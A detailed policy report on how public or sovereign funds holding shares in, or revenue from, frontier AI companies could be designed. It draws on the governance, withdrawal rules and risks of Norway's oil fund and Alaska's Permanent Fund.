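# Governing public funds that hold shares in or revenue from frontier AI companies

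## What a public fund holding AI shares is and what its designers must decide

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns and manages for a public purpose. Norway and Azerbaijan built theirs from oil revenue, and Botswana built its fund from diamond revenue. In the past two years, legislators, governments and AI companies have proposed funds that would own part of the companies that train the most capable AI models, or receive a share of their profits, and pay the proceeds to citizens. These AI developers are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI). Some state funds already hold shares in them, as does the OpenAI Foundation, a charity. This report therefore uses the wider term "public fund" for any fund that exists for the public's benefit, whether a state or a charity owns it.

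Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, says a sovereign wealth fund is usually a government entity with professional investors on its staff and laws that fix how money comes in, when it may go out and why. The funds otherwise differ considerably, and Rozanov, who proposed a definition in 2005, holds that no typical one exists. Das, in *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, puts their combined assets at about 12% of world GDP, up from 3–4% in 2008. That year, a group of funds drafted the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code of 24 points on how to run a sovereign wealth fund.

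### What a share gives its owner

A fund that owns 50 million of a company's one billion shares has an equity stake of 5%. If the company is worth $200 billion, each share is worth $200 and the stake is worth $10 billion. If the company pays $2 billion in dividends, the fund receives $100 million, a cash yield of 1%. The fund also casts 5% of the votes when shareholders elect directors. If the share price doubles, the stake gains $10 billion in value, but the fund has no extra cash for citizens until it sells shares.

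The fund's 5% stake will probably shrink. Growing companies raise money by issuing new shares, and each issue lowers the percentage that existing owners hold, which investors call dilution. If the company sells 250 million new shares at $200, the fund's stake falls to 4%. The fund has less voting power but has lost no money, because the sale brings in $50 billion and 4% of a $250 billion company is still $10 billion. If the company instead gives those shares away, it is still worth $200 billion but has 1.25 billion shares worth $160 each, and the fund's stake falls to $8 billion. Whether dilution costs the fund money depends on the price of the new shares, but the fund loses voting power either way unless it buys 5% of each issue.

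Companies can also issue different classes of shares, so describing a stake as "five percent of an AI developer" is incomplete without naming the class. Suppose the founders hold 100 million of the original one billion shares, with ten votes each, and all other shares carry one vote. The founders then own 10% of the company and cast about 53% of the votes, while the fund's 5% stake carries 2.6%. Some classes carry no votes. In private companies, investors often hold preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary shares. If those investors are entitled to the first $50 billion and the company sells for $60 billion, the ordinary shareholders divide $10 billion, and a fund with a tenth of the ordinary shares gets $1 billion.

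### How AI wealth can reach a fund

The simplest way for a government to acquire shares is to receive them as a gift. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. A gift costs the state nothing up front, but the donor chooses the amount and class of shares, and may hope for something in return. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable.

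A tax paid in shares is compulsory, unlike a donation. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a Senate bill, would collect 50% of certain AI companies' stock once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a smaller, yearly tax. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, reports that under Altman's idea the most highly valued companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in stock instead of cash. If a company paid this tax with new shares every year and issued no others, a fund that never sold would own about 22% of it after ten years. The legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz also favor an equity tax. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, reports their argument that the government bears no expense because the company issues the shares for free. The expense falls on the existing owners, who in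 the example above would lose the $40 billion that the fund gains from 250 million free shares.

States can also buy shares. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites Britain, which launched a £500 million AI venture fund this year, and China, whose government-backed funds have invested in AI firms for more than a decade. When a state buys shares at market price, the public gains nothing immediately and benefits later only if the shares do better than other uses of the money would have. A state that runs a deficit also has to borrow to buy them.

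A government can convert grants into shares by asking for equity in exchange for public money that was going to a company anyway. The US government got its stake in the chipmaker Intel this way. *Wind of change*, an article in the newsletter Better Than Random, calls the deal a grant-to-equity swap that needed neither legislation nor new money. India may do something similar with the AI company Sarvam, which has had public support. Kalash also mentions warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set now.

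Finally, a fund can take a share of profits or revenue without owning shares in the company, as the US government has tried with some chip exports. A claim on one percent of revenue stays at one percent however many new shares the company issues, and the company pays it in cash. But the fund gets no votes, and it gains nothing from a rising share price unless revenue rises too.

### The difference from oil

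In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote the Senate bill, cites oil in Norway and Alaska as his precedent and calls human knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil". The comparison may be right about who deserves the money, but it misleads about what the fund would do.

An oil fund exists to move a country's wealth out of oil. In *Implementing the Santiago Principles* (2016), a set of case studies from the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, Azerbaijan's State Oil Fund says one of its aims is to turn finite hydrocarbon reserves into financial assets. The state sells oil and uses the proceeds to buy shares and bonds in other industries and countries. If the oil price later collapses, new deposits shrink, but the earlier investments need not lose value.

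Most AI proposals do not include such a conversion. The fund would hold shares in the AI companies themselves, much as if Norway had invested its savings in oil drillers. A slump in AI would then reduce both the fund's existing wealth and its future deposits. AI shares do have an advantage over oil, because a company need not run dry as a reservoir does. A fund can therefore keep its shares for good, and one that sells early gives up later growth. But oil brings in cash from the start, whereas Schena describes AI companies as "high-growth and cash-hungry".

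Designers must also decide where the fund's assets will come from. The Hoover Institution contrasts the Sanders plan, which starts with a transfer of private stock, with Norway's fund, which grew from petroleum revenue, and Canada's pension fund, which invests contributions from workers and employers. OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund is closer to Norway's model, since it could invest both in AI companies and in the many firms that use AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the company's ideas as early and exploratory, and the text Gardels quotes leaves open how to seed the fund.

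### Reasons for public ownership, and the case for only taxing

Sanders's main reason is the training data. AI developers built their models from books, code, journalism and conversations, mostly, he argues, without permission or payment. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). The paper also notes that the court in Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit by authors, held that training on copyrighted books was fair use. That ruling weakens the legal claim, though perhaps not the moral one. The argument is also stronger on whether the companies owe something than on whom they owe. A novelist might reasonably ask for a license fee instead of a citizen's dividend, and the many foreigners whose writing went into the models would get nothing from an American fund.

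Public research is a second ground for a public stake. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a familiar pattern of "public risk, private reward" in medicine, where valuable drugs often trace back to public grants. It warns that AI could deepen this pattern, because models train on research papers, public biobanks and scientific software. It proposes only that, when a discovery used state-funded computing or data, part of the licensing royalties should go back to the public computing facility. The claim is strong when the state can point to a particular grant or machine, but if it justified public ownership of half of a whole company, it would also justify public stakes in much of the drug and electronics industries.

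A public stake would also act as insurance against job loss. If AI replaces workers, wages fall while AI companies presumably gain. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) would put AI shares into individual citizens' accounts when unemployment is only about 5%, because accounts need time to grow. It lists AI sovereign wealth funds only for unemployment beyond historical peaks, among mechanisms that the company says it is not yet ready to advocate. Sanders counts Anthropic among those who have proposed such funds, but *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (Anthropic, 2025) only offered them as one of nine ideas for further study. Evidence of job loss from AI is thin so far. Anthropic points to weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in exposed occupations, but the Congressional Research Service found no sign of widespread disruption from AI as of July 2026. Even if jobs are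 lost, owning shares does not by itself send money to the people who lose them, and Schena points out that a law would have to do that.

The worry about concentrated wealth has the most theory behind it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for listed shares, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). According to The Decoder, OpenAI has warned that the gains may go mostly to a few firms like OpenAI. In the paper's model, production needs both machines and thinking. Once AI can do all the thinking, thinking becomes abundant, machines become the scarce input, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns them. This supports broad ownership of capital, but it weakens the case for a fund that holds only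 AI developers, because the scarce machines are computing hardware and robots. The share of income that goes to AI software eventually falls toward zero, perhaps after a temporary surge, so such a fund would do well in the long run only to the extent that the developers own the hardware.

A government could instead tax profits without owning shares, which in theory can have the same effect. In the same model, a tax at rate t on income from capital, paid out equally to everyone, multiplies the variance of incomes by (1 − t)² in the long run. At 50%, the income gap between any two people halves, just as it would if a public fund owned half of all capital and shared out the income. Faivre and Cen add that companies already file taxes, governments already audit them, and Congress can pass a tax by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. The state also doesn't have to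 choose companies or vote as a shareholder. However, a company that reports no profit pays no profits tax, even if investors value it at a trillion dollars. Owners can also move capital abroad or hide it. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to have worse incentives under a tax than under shared ownership, though they call this speculative, and a compulsory transfer of shares would also give companies a reason to leave. A tax seems better for funding spending soon from existing profits, while ownership is better where most of the value appears in share prices years before it appears in profits.

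### What the designers must decide

Anyone who still wants a fund has to decide how much may leave it each year, how much of it may stay in AI companies, and how to handle conflicts among the owner's interests. The Santiago Principles address these questions only in general terms. Under them, a fund should have public rules on withdrawals, an investment policy that fits the owner's tolerance for risk, and managers who work independently.

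A withdrawal rule determines how much a fund pays out each year. Alaska uses a percent-of-market-value rule, under which the fund pays out a set percentage of its average value over several years. A fund that holds only AI shares could use a 5% rule with a five-year average. If it is worth $100 billion for four years and $50 billion in the fifth, its average value is $90 billion, so it must pay out $4.5 billion, or 9% of its current value. With a cash yield of 1%, dividends cover $0.5 billion, and the fund must sell $4 billion of shares after losing half its value.

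An investment limit can cap the share of a company that a fund owns, or it can cap concentration, the degree to which the fund's value rests on a few companies or one industry. Norway's fund has the first kind of limit and may hold no more than 10% of a listed company, except for real estate firms. Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies* compares this cap with the senator's proposed 50%. An ownership cap limits the fund's power over a company but does not necessarily limit concentration. If a $2 trillion fund owns 5% of a $1 trillion AI developer, that stake is 2.5% of its wealth. A new fund could hold the same stake as its only asset and still comply with Norway's cap. IFSWF's *Concentration and Convergence* (2026) finds that existing funds' disclosed direct investments are highly diversified across industries despite the AI boom. Selling AI shares to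 buy the US stock market would still leave a fund with substantial exposure to AI, because eight technology companies with large AI activities make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A government that owns shares in AI companies has a conflict of interest because it also regulates them and buys from them. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* argues that a government shareholder would tend to protect incumbents and slow innovation. The standard defense is arm's-length management, in which politicians set the fund's mandate but do not choose its investments or decide how it votes. Sanders proposes nearly the opposite, using the public's votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens. The Santiago Principles, however, say that a fund which votes should do so to protect the financial value of its investments. Voting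 to hold back a profitable but dangerous model would protect citizens but reduce that value, at least in the short run.

A company's own rules can also limit a fund's influence, however many shares it holds. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its ordinary shareholders, helps choose those directors. If such a body filled three of five board seats, a fund that held every ordinary share would still pick only two directors. The board might then lawfully give up profit for safety, which would leave the fund less to pay out. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, controls the company on which its own wealth depends, so it can decide for itself whether to give up profit for safety.

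## Norway's oil fund: spending the expected return and owning a little of everything

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund and one of the precedents that Sanders cites. The Storting, Norway's parliament, created it in 1990 as the Petroleum Fund, and the first money arrived in 1996. According to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), it was worth NOK 22,014 billion on 30 September 2026, or about $2.3 trillion. Most of this wealth came from investing. Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund, reports in *The investments* (2026) that by June the state had paid in about NOK 5,600 billion, net of withdrawals, and returns had added about NOK 15,100 billion. A weaker krone accounts for the rest.

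### From oil income to the budget

All of the state's net income from petroleum goes into the fund. The Norwegian government's *Government Pension Fund Act* (2020) defines this income as taxes on oil companies and other petroleum revenue, minus the state's petroleum spending. The fund also keeps its investment returns. Money can leave the fund only if the Storting votes to transfer it to the central government budget, a rule that was already in an older text of the Act, the Norwegian government's *Provisions on the Management of the Government Pension Fund*. Norwegians therefore benefit from the fund through public services and lower taxes, not through direct payments.

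Each year the state transfers its oil income to the fund after subtracting the non-oil budget deficit, which is the gap between what the government spends and what it collects from everything except petroleum. If it receives NOK 900 billion from petroleum and has a non-oil deficit of NOK 570 billion, it keeps the 570 billion and sends the fund the other 330 billion. The actual net transfer in 2025 was NOK 327 billion. Because the state keeps this money before it reaches the fund, the fund's accounts show no withdrawals for 2025 or the first half of 2026, which is rather misleading. The Norwegian finance ministry's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) estimated that the fund would finance about 24% of that year's budget. A year later, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), also from the ministry, put the share at about 27%.

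### The 3% rule

Norway's fiscal rule limits how much of this money the government spends. Over time, transfers should match the fund's expected real (after-inflation) return, which the ministry estimates at 3%. If the fund earns 3% above inflation and pays out 3%, it keeps its purchasing power, so later generations get as much from the oil as the present one. Until 2017 the government assumed 4%, the figure given in *Background*, a Norwegian government page on the fiscal framework. The fund was worth NOK 21,268 billion at the end of 2025, so 4% would be about NOK 851 billion a year and 3% about NOK 638 billion.

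The lower figure looks cautious so far, because the fund's real return after costs has averaged 4.5% a year since 1998. But strong recent markets have raised that average. Norway's central bank writes in *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (Norges Bank, 2026) that the fund's shares returned more than 70% over the past three years and that Norway cannot expect this to continue.

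The 3% is a long-run guideline, and the Storting can exceed it in any year. The ministry says that withdrawals in a normal year should be well below 3%, so that the state can spend more in a deep recession or after a large fall in the fund's value. In the pandemic, for example, Norway could draw on its savings while most other countries borrowed to pay for their emergency measures, as the government noted in a white paper at the time. No formula fixes how far spending may rise above 3% or how quickly it must come back down, so the rule works only if the political parties agree to return to it. So far they have, though rising markets made this easier because the same percentage of a growing fund pays for more each year.

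The fund also earned NOK 443 billion in dividends, interest and similar income in 2025, a cash yield of about 2.1%. Even if Norway's oil income stopped, this would cover roughly 70% of a full 3% payout, and the fund could raise the rest by selling less than 1% of its assets a year. An AI fund with a 1% yield would have to sell 2% of its assets a year to pay out the same 3%.

### Foreign shares, small stakes and the Equinor exception

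The fund invests only outside Norway. This keeps oil money from flooding a small economy and causing a short boom and painful adjustment like those in other resource-rich countries. It also makes Norway's savings less dependent on an economy that already relies on oil.

The finance ministry sets a benchmark index, a model portfolio of 70% shares and 30% bonds. The index covers thousands of companies and weights them roughly by market value, but gives North America somewhat less than its market share. When shares move too far from 70% of the portfolio, a rule requires the fund to rebalance, so it sells shares after a boom and buys them after a crash. Norges Bank may depart from the index within limits but does so very little. The ministry attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the index, which leaves about 3% for the managers' departures from the index.

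The fund therefore owns a very small stake in each of about 7,100 companies, and about 1.5% of the world's listed companies overall, according to Hindustan Times' *World's largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* (2026). This spread comes mostly from the fund's benchmark. Its 10% ownership cap, which Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global* raises to 30% for listed real estate companies, hardly affects its holdings in the largest technology companies. At the end of 2025 the fund owned 1.26% of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, and 1.26% of Microsoft, according to Oninvest's *The world's largest sovereign fund has cut stakes in U.S. bigtechs*. The Nvidia stake is worth $65.4 billion. The cap would let the fund raise that stake to 10%, or about $520 billion, which is more than a fifth of the fund's total wealth.

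The Norwegian state owns about two-thirds of Equinor, the oil producer formerly called Statoil, but it holds those shares directly rather than through the fund. The fund's present rules would prevent it from taking them over, because Equinor is Norwegian and the stake is far above the 10% limit. Moving the shares into the fund would also tie its savings to oil again. Equinor's dividends still add to the fund's income because they count as petroleum revenue, and when the state buys Equinor shares, it deducts the price from that income. Norway thus keeps its controlling stake in an important company separate from its national savings. The Sanders plan would combine the two, and a fund that owned half of each AI developer would resemble Norway's position in Equinor more than its oil fund.

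### Who decides what

The Storting, Norway's parliament, passes the Act governing the fund, votes on each year's transfer to the budget and endorses the main choices about risk, including holding 70% of the fund in shares. The finance ministry sets the benchmark, the ethical guidelines and the mandate under which Norges Bank manages the fund. The bank's investment arm chooses which companies to invest in and how to vote the fund's shares without asking the ministry. It voted on 75,757 resolutions in the first half of 2026.

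The Council on Ethics investigates companies that may have broken the guidelines. The ministry appoints the council's members on the recommendation of Norges Bank, the central bank, but neither directs the council's professional judgments. Until November 2025, the council could recommend that the fund exclude a company, and the bank's executive board decided whether to do so.

The ministry insists that the fund is only a tool for long-term saving, and that politicians should pursue other goals through the budget. Norway has had some success in keeping to this. Its small stakes probably help, because a minister could achieve little with 1.26% of the votes at Microsoft but would be far more tempted to use a 50% stake for other goals.

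### What an AI crash would cost Norway

Norway's oil fund has a large exposure to AI even though it spreads its money widely. Technology companies made up 32.2% of the fund's shares in June 2026, or 23% of all its assets, according to NTV's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar zarar açıkladı* (2026). MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reports that ten companies, mostly American technology giants, account for more than 20% of the share portfolio. The sector figure is only a rough guide to AI exposure, since some technology companies have little to do with AI and investors also value companies in other sectors for the gains they expect from AI. Trond Grande, the fund's deputy chief executive, told Reuters in October that the fund holds less of some big technology companies than the index does.

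Every year the managers publish estimates of what the fund would lose in extreme events. For the portfolio at the end of 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* includes an "AI correction", in which heavy spending on AI fails to raise productivity. Investors expect less cash from companies and demand a higher return for the risk of owning shares, so share prices fall. The damage spreads as people whose portfolios have shrunk spend less and companies find it harder to raise money. Central banks cut short-term interest rates and long-term rates also fall somewhat, which makes existing bonds more valuable. The managers convert this scenario into changes in dividend growth, interest rates and the other main drivers of prices, then recalculate the value of each type of asset.

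| Asset | Value before (NOK billion) | Change | Gain or loss (NOK billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Real estate and infrastructure | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund, including cash | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

The managers estimate that a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would reduce the same portfolio's value by about 30%. The previous year's AI scenario produced a fall of 18%. Markets became more concentrated between the two AI scenarios, but the managers also assumed a harsher crash in the later one, so the difference does not show that the risk doubled in a year.

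The gain on bonds is perhaps the most doubtful assumption. When interest rates rose in 2022, the fund's bonds and shares fell together, and bonds lost money again in the third quarter of 2026. If bonds only kept their value in the AI scenario, the fund would lose about 38%. The managers do not give the scenario a probability. They choose such events for their severity and consider them fairly unlikely. If it happened, 3% of the fund would be about NOK 220 billion a year less than before. Norway spends less than 3% in normal years partly to prepare for such a fall.

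In February 2026 the ministry asked Norges Bank to assess the concentration. The bank advised against a cap on any single company, sector or country. It calculated that, since 1994, a low cap on individual companies would have produced a lower return than a higher cap or none. A cap on technology would miss AI exposure in other sectors, and a cap on single companies would stop working if a very large company split in two, even though the fund would still own the same businesses.

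These practical objections seem stronger than the historical one. A test that starts in 1994 covers a period when the largest companies did very well. Norges Bank itself notes that US market concentration peaked in the late 1960s and around 2000, and that about a decade of weak returns followed each peak, although two cases are weak evidence. The bank would consider putting more money into unlisted assets over time, but otherwise accepts the risk as part of owning the market.

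### The suspended ethics rules

The fund's large holdings also became part of a dispute over ethics. Since 2004 Norway has had guidelines for excluding companies from the fund. They cover makers of tobacco and certain weapons, large coal businesses, and companies that contribute to serious wrongs such as human rights abuses in war. The fund had excluded 180 companies by November 2025, according to the Norwegian government's *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025), the mandate for a committee to review the guidelines. The fund's ethics council published its reasoning, and many other investors followed its advice.

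The dispute began with the war in Gaza. In August 2025 the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintained bombers for the war (Wergeland and Lydersen 2026, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*). Later that month the fund dropped five Israeli companies and Caterpillar, the American manufacturer whose bulldozers had demolished homes in Gaza. The US State Department objected.

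In October, finance minister Jens Stoltenberg told the Storting that the rules might soon affect much larger companies. According to the pensions magazine IPE, he said that a UN rapporteur's report on the Palestinian territories had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and that the council was investigating several technology companies. He said a fund that could not own the world's largest companies "can hardly remain a global index fund".

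The Storting approved the review on 4 November by 85 votes to 17, as Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reports, and paused all new exclusions. Under the temporary arrangement described in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), the council still looks for companies that violate the guidelines, but it only informs Norges Bank about them. Under its ordinary mandate, the bank can talk to a company, vote against its management or sell its shares. The council no longer publishes these assessments, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the bank acts on them.

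Fear of having to sell the technology holdings clearly played a part, since both Stoltenberg and the committee's mandate gave it as a reason. It is much less clear that a forced sale was likely. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, says in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the decision "had no root in reality". An investigation did not have to end in a recommendation, and the bank's board could have rejected any recommendation that was made.

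The government had other reasons too. Norway had just ordered £10 billion of warships from BAE, which the fund excluded over nuclear weapons, and Stoltenberg called this a paradox in The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). Ingrid Fiskaa of the Socialist Left party blamed fear of President Trump's reaction, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice*. Stoltenberg denied acting under foreign pressure, according to ECO's *Noruega relaxa regras de investimento do fundo soberano* (2025). The financial and diplomatic motives are hard to separate, because excluding Microsoft would have changed the portfolio and probably angered Washington. Either way, Norway had more to lose from a sale than Microsoft did. A fund with most of its wealth in a few AI developers would find it even harder to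 enforce an ethical rule against them.

The review committee, under former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on 15 October 2026. Under its proposals, the council would assess the risk that a company is violating ethical norms but would no longer recommend a response. The fund could also buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France. Economic considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones, according to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026). In the opinion piece *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, Schjerva (2026) argues that Google, Microsoft and Tesla may in effect be largely safe from exclusion. The proposals now go to public consultation, and Realtid expects the Storting to vote in mid-2027 (*Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*). The temporary rules apply until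 then.

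## Alaska's Permanent Fund: paying citizens directly and the fight over the payout

Proposals for an AI fund most often cite Alaska as a model because it pays residents in cash. Alaska has sent almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, whereas Norway's oil savings reach citizens through the national budget. In 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans were due $1,000 each plus $200 toward energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, a sovereign wealth fund that held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

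### From oil royalties to a check

Alaskan voters created the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least 25% of the royalties and similar payments the state receives for its oil and other minerals must go into the fund. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund* explains that state law raises this to 50% for leases signed after 1979. The rest of the oil money goes to the state budget, so Alaska saves a much smaller share of its oil revenue than Norway does.

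The fund has two accounts. The principal holds the royalties, and the legislature cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment. The earnings reserve receives the fund's realized income, meaning dividends, interest, rent and the profit from assets the managers have sold. A simple majority of the legislature can spend the reserve if the governor agrees. The managers invest both accounts as a single portfolio and separate them only in the bookkeeping.

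The legislature's first dividend plan, in 1980, paid people more the longer they had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court struck it down for treating residents unequally, and in 1982 the state paid every eligible resident $1,000. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula that the state then used for more than three decades. The fund corporation takes 21% of the fund's total realized income over the last five fiscal years, which is slightly more than one average year's income. The state divides half of that amount equally among eligible residents as dividends.

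In the five fiscal years to June 2025, for example, realized income was about $25.0 billion. The formula takes 21% of this, or $5.25 billion, and allocates half, about $2.6 billion, to dividends. Divided among 600,000 people, that is roughly $4,400 each before administrative costs. The state actually paid $1,000 in 2025 because it no longer follows the formula.

### The veto and the court ruling

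Alaska's oil revenue collapsed in 2014, leaving a large budget deficit. In May 2016 the legislature approved the usual transfer for dividends, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million, and the legislature did not vote to override him. Residents each received $1,022, about half what they had expected.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently set aside the fund's income for dividends, so that the money would be transferred each year without a vote and could not be vetoed. But Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to earmark revenue for a special purpose, and the court held in 2017 that the amendment exempted only royalties going into the fund, not income coming out of it. The dividend therefore has to compete for funding every year like any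 other state program. The Alaska Department of Law said the ruling also made the legislature's own 2017 cut to the dividend lawful.

The formula is still in state law, but legislatures have chosen the amount ever since. An AI fund could run into the same problem, because a statute that promises citizens a dividend may not be binding if the constitution gives the legislature control of spending each year.

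### The percent-of-market-value draw

In 2018 Alaska passed a law that limits how much the state can withdraw from the fund each year for dividends and government services combined. The limit was 5.25% of the fund's average value for the first three years and has been 5% since, the rate the Senate's AI fund bill also uses. The average covers the first five of the previous six fiscal years, leaving out the most recent.

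Alaska's fiscal years end in June. For the year to June 2027, the state averages the fund's values at the end of the 2021 to 2025 fiscal years, in billions of dollars:

(81.5 + 75.9 + 77.6 + 80.0 + 84.7) ÷ 5 = 79.9

The draw is 5% of this, or $4.0 billion. The fund had already grown to $91.9 billion when that year began, so the state is taking about 4.3% of it. The lag has kept the actual rate below 5% in most years since 2019, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Celebrating 50 Years* (2026) puts that rate between 3.8% and 4.5%. Leaving out the latest year also lets legislators know the size of the draw before they write the budget.

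The delay can frustrate people after a boom. The fund grew 26% in the year to June 2021, but the next year's draw stayed at $3.1 billion. Governor Mike Dunleavy and some Republican legislators wanted to exceed the limit and pay an extra dividend out of the record returns, according to the Juneau Empire's *Permanent fund earnings were record breaking but annual draws are average*.

After a crash, the delay protects the budget at the fund's expense. If the fund fell by half to $46 billion by June 2027, the following year's draw would still be $4.1 billion, because it is based on an average that ends in June 2026. A year later, the draw would fall only to $3.8 billion.

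### Why the dividend moves with politics

The 2018 law did not set how much of the draw should go to dividends. The table compares recent payments with the fund's value and the draw available to pay them. The payment figures through 2025 are from the findings of the Senate's AI fund bill, and the 2026 figure is the full $1,200 check that *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026) describes. The 2022 and 2024 payments also included energy relief.

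| Year | Payment per person | Fund value in June ($ billion) | Draw for the following 12 months ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | 75.9 | 3.4 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | 77.6 | 3.5 |
| 2024 | $1,702 | 80.0 | 3.7 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | 84.7 | 3.8 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | 91.9 | 4.0 |

The fund and the draw grew every year in the table, while the payment fell by almost two-thirds. The largest payment followed a year in which the fund had lost value. In 2022, oil prices were high, the state had money to spare, and there was an election. Investment returns determine how much the state can take from the fund, but the dividend depends on what else legislators want to pay for.

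The annual draw from the fund now provides about two-thirds of the revenue that the legislature can spend freely. In 2025, dividends under the old formula would have taken roughly 70% of the draw, while the $1,000 dividend actually paid took about 16%. Every extra $100 per person costs about $60 million, which could otherwise fund schools or police, or let the state avoid a tax.

Walker, who made the first cut, was running for governor again in June 2026 when he proposed ending the program with a final payment of $10,000 to each recipient, as Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*. That would cost about $6 billion, the same as ten years of $1,000 dividends.

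### How a $76 billion fund can run short of money

The state calculates its draw from the value of the whole fund but can take the money only from the earnings reserve. If the reserve is empty, the state cannot pay the draw, however large the principal is. On 31 May 2023 the fund held just under $76.1 billion, but only $4.8 billion of the reserve was uncommitted, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *Permanent Fund could run out of spendable money in three years* (2023).

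Part of the difficulty is that the fund's interest, dividends and rent do not cover the draw. In fiscal year 2025, they brought in about $2.0 billion, while the draw was $3.7 billion. The managers have to cover the difference by selling assets at a profit, and the timing of sales is uneven, especially for private companies and real estate. Realized income was only $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2023 but $8.2 billion in 2026.

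The reserve also has to protect the principal from inflation, because the principal keeps none of the realized income and would lose purchasing power without a yearly transfer. Legislators skipped this transfer in five of the seven years from 2016 to 2022. They also moved almost $13 billion from the reserve into the principal between 2020 and 2023, partly to catch up. This kept later politicians from spending the money, but it left much less for the draw. In a fund with two accounts, a legislature can therefore run the reserve short by saving too much as well as by spending too much.

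In *A Rules-Based Permanent-Endowment Model for Alaska*, a paper for the fund's trustees, Rietveld (2024) estimated how soon the reserve might run out, starting from its mid-2023 balance of $10.5 billion. If the fund earned a steady 7.45% a year, close to its long-run average, the reserve would shrink to $3.0 billion by mid-2027, less than the next year's draw. If the fund earned almost nothing, the reserve would be empty by then, even though the fund as a whole would still hold $64 billion.

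Rietveld also replayed eleven 20-year periods of American stock and bond returns since 1900. In seven of them, the reserve at some point could not cover the full draw. In a third test, using 2,000 random simulations, the reserve ran out at least once within ten years in 20% of cases. In the same exercise in December 2021, when the reserve held about twice as much, the risk was below 5%. The risk therefore depends heavily on the starting balance, so these results describe 2023 better than the present.

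The reserve has since recovered. In June 2026 it held $10.6 billion of realized earnings on top of the $4.0 billion set aside for the next draw. Good markets helped, as did the legislature's decision to skip that year's inflation transfer, an estimated $1.5 billion. If the managers made no more profitable sales and the legislature made no more transfers, the reserve and $2 billion a year in cash income could pay for about five further draws. A long slump could still cause a shortage.

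### The proposal to merge the accounts

Since 2000, the trustees have asked for the fund to be held in a single account. Under their plan, the constitution would limit the draw to 5% of the fund's average value, and the legislature could spend nothing else from the fund except management costs. *The Impact of Constitutionalizing the POMV and Capping the Draw*, a briefing for legislators, calculates that this would protect 95% of the fund in any year, compared with about 73% now. The state could always pay the draw, because the managers could sell any asset to fund it. The legislature would still decide how much of the draw to pay out as dividends.

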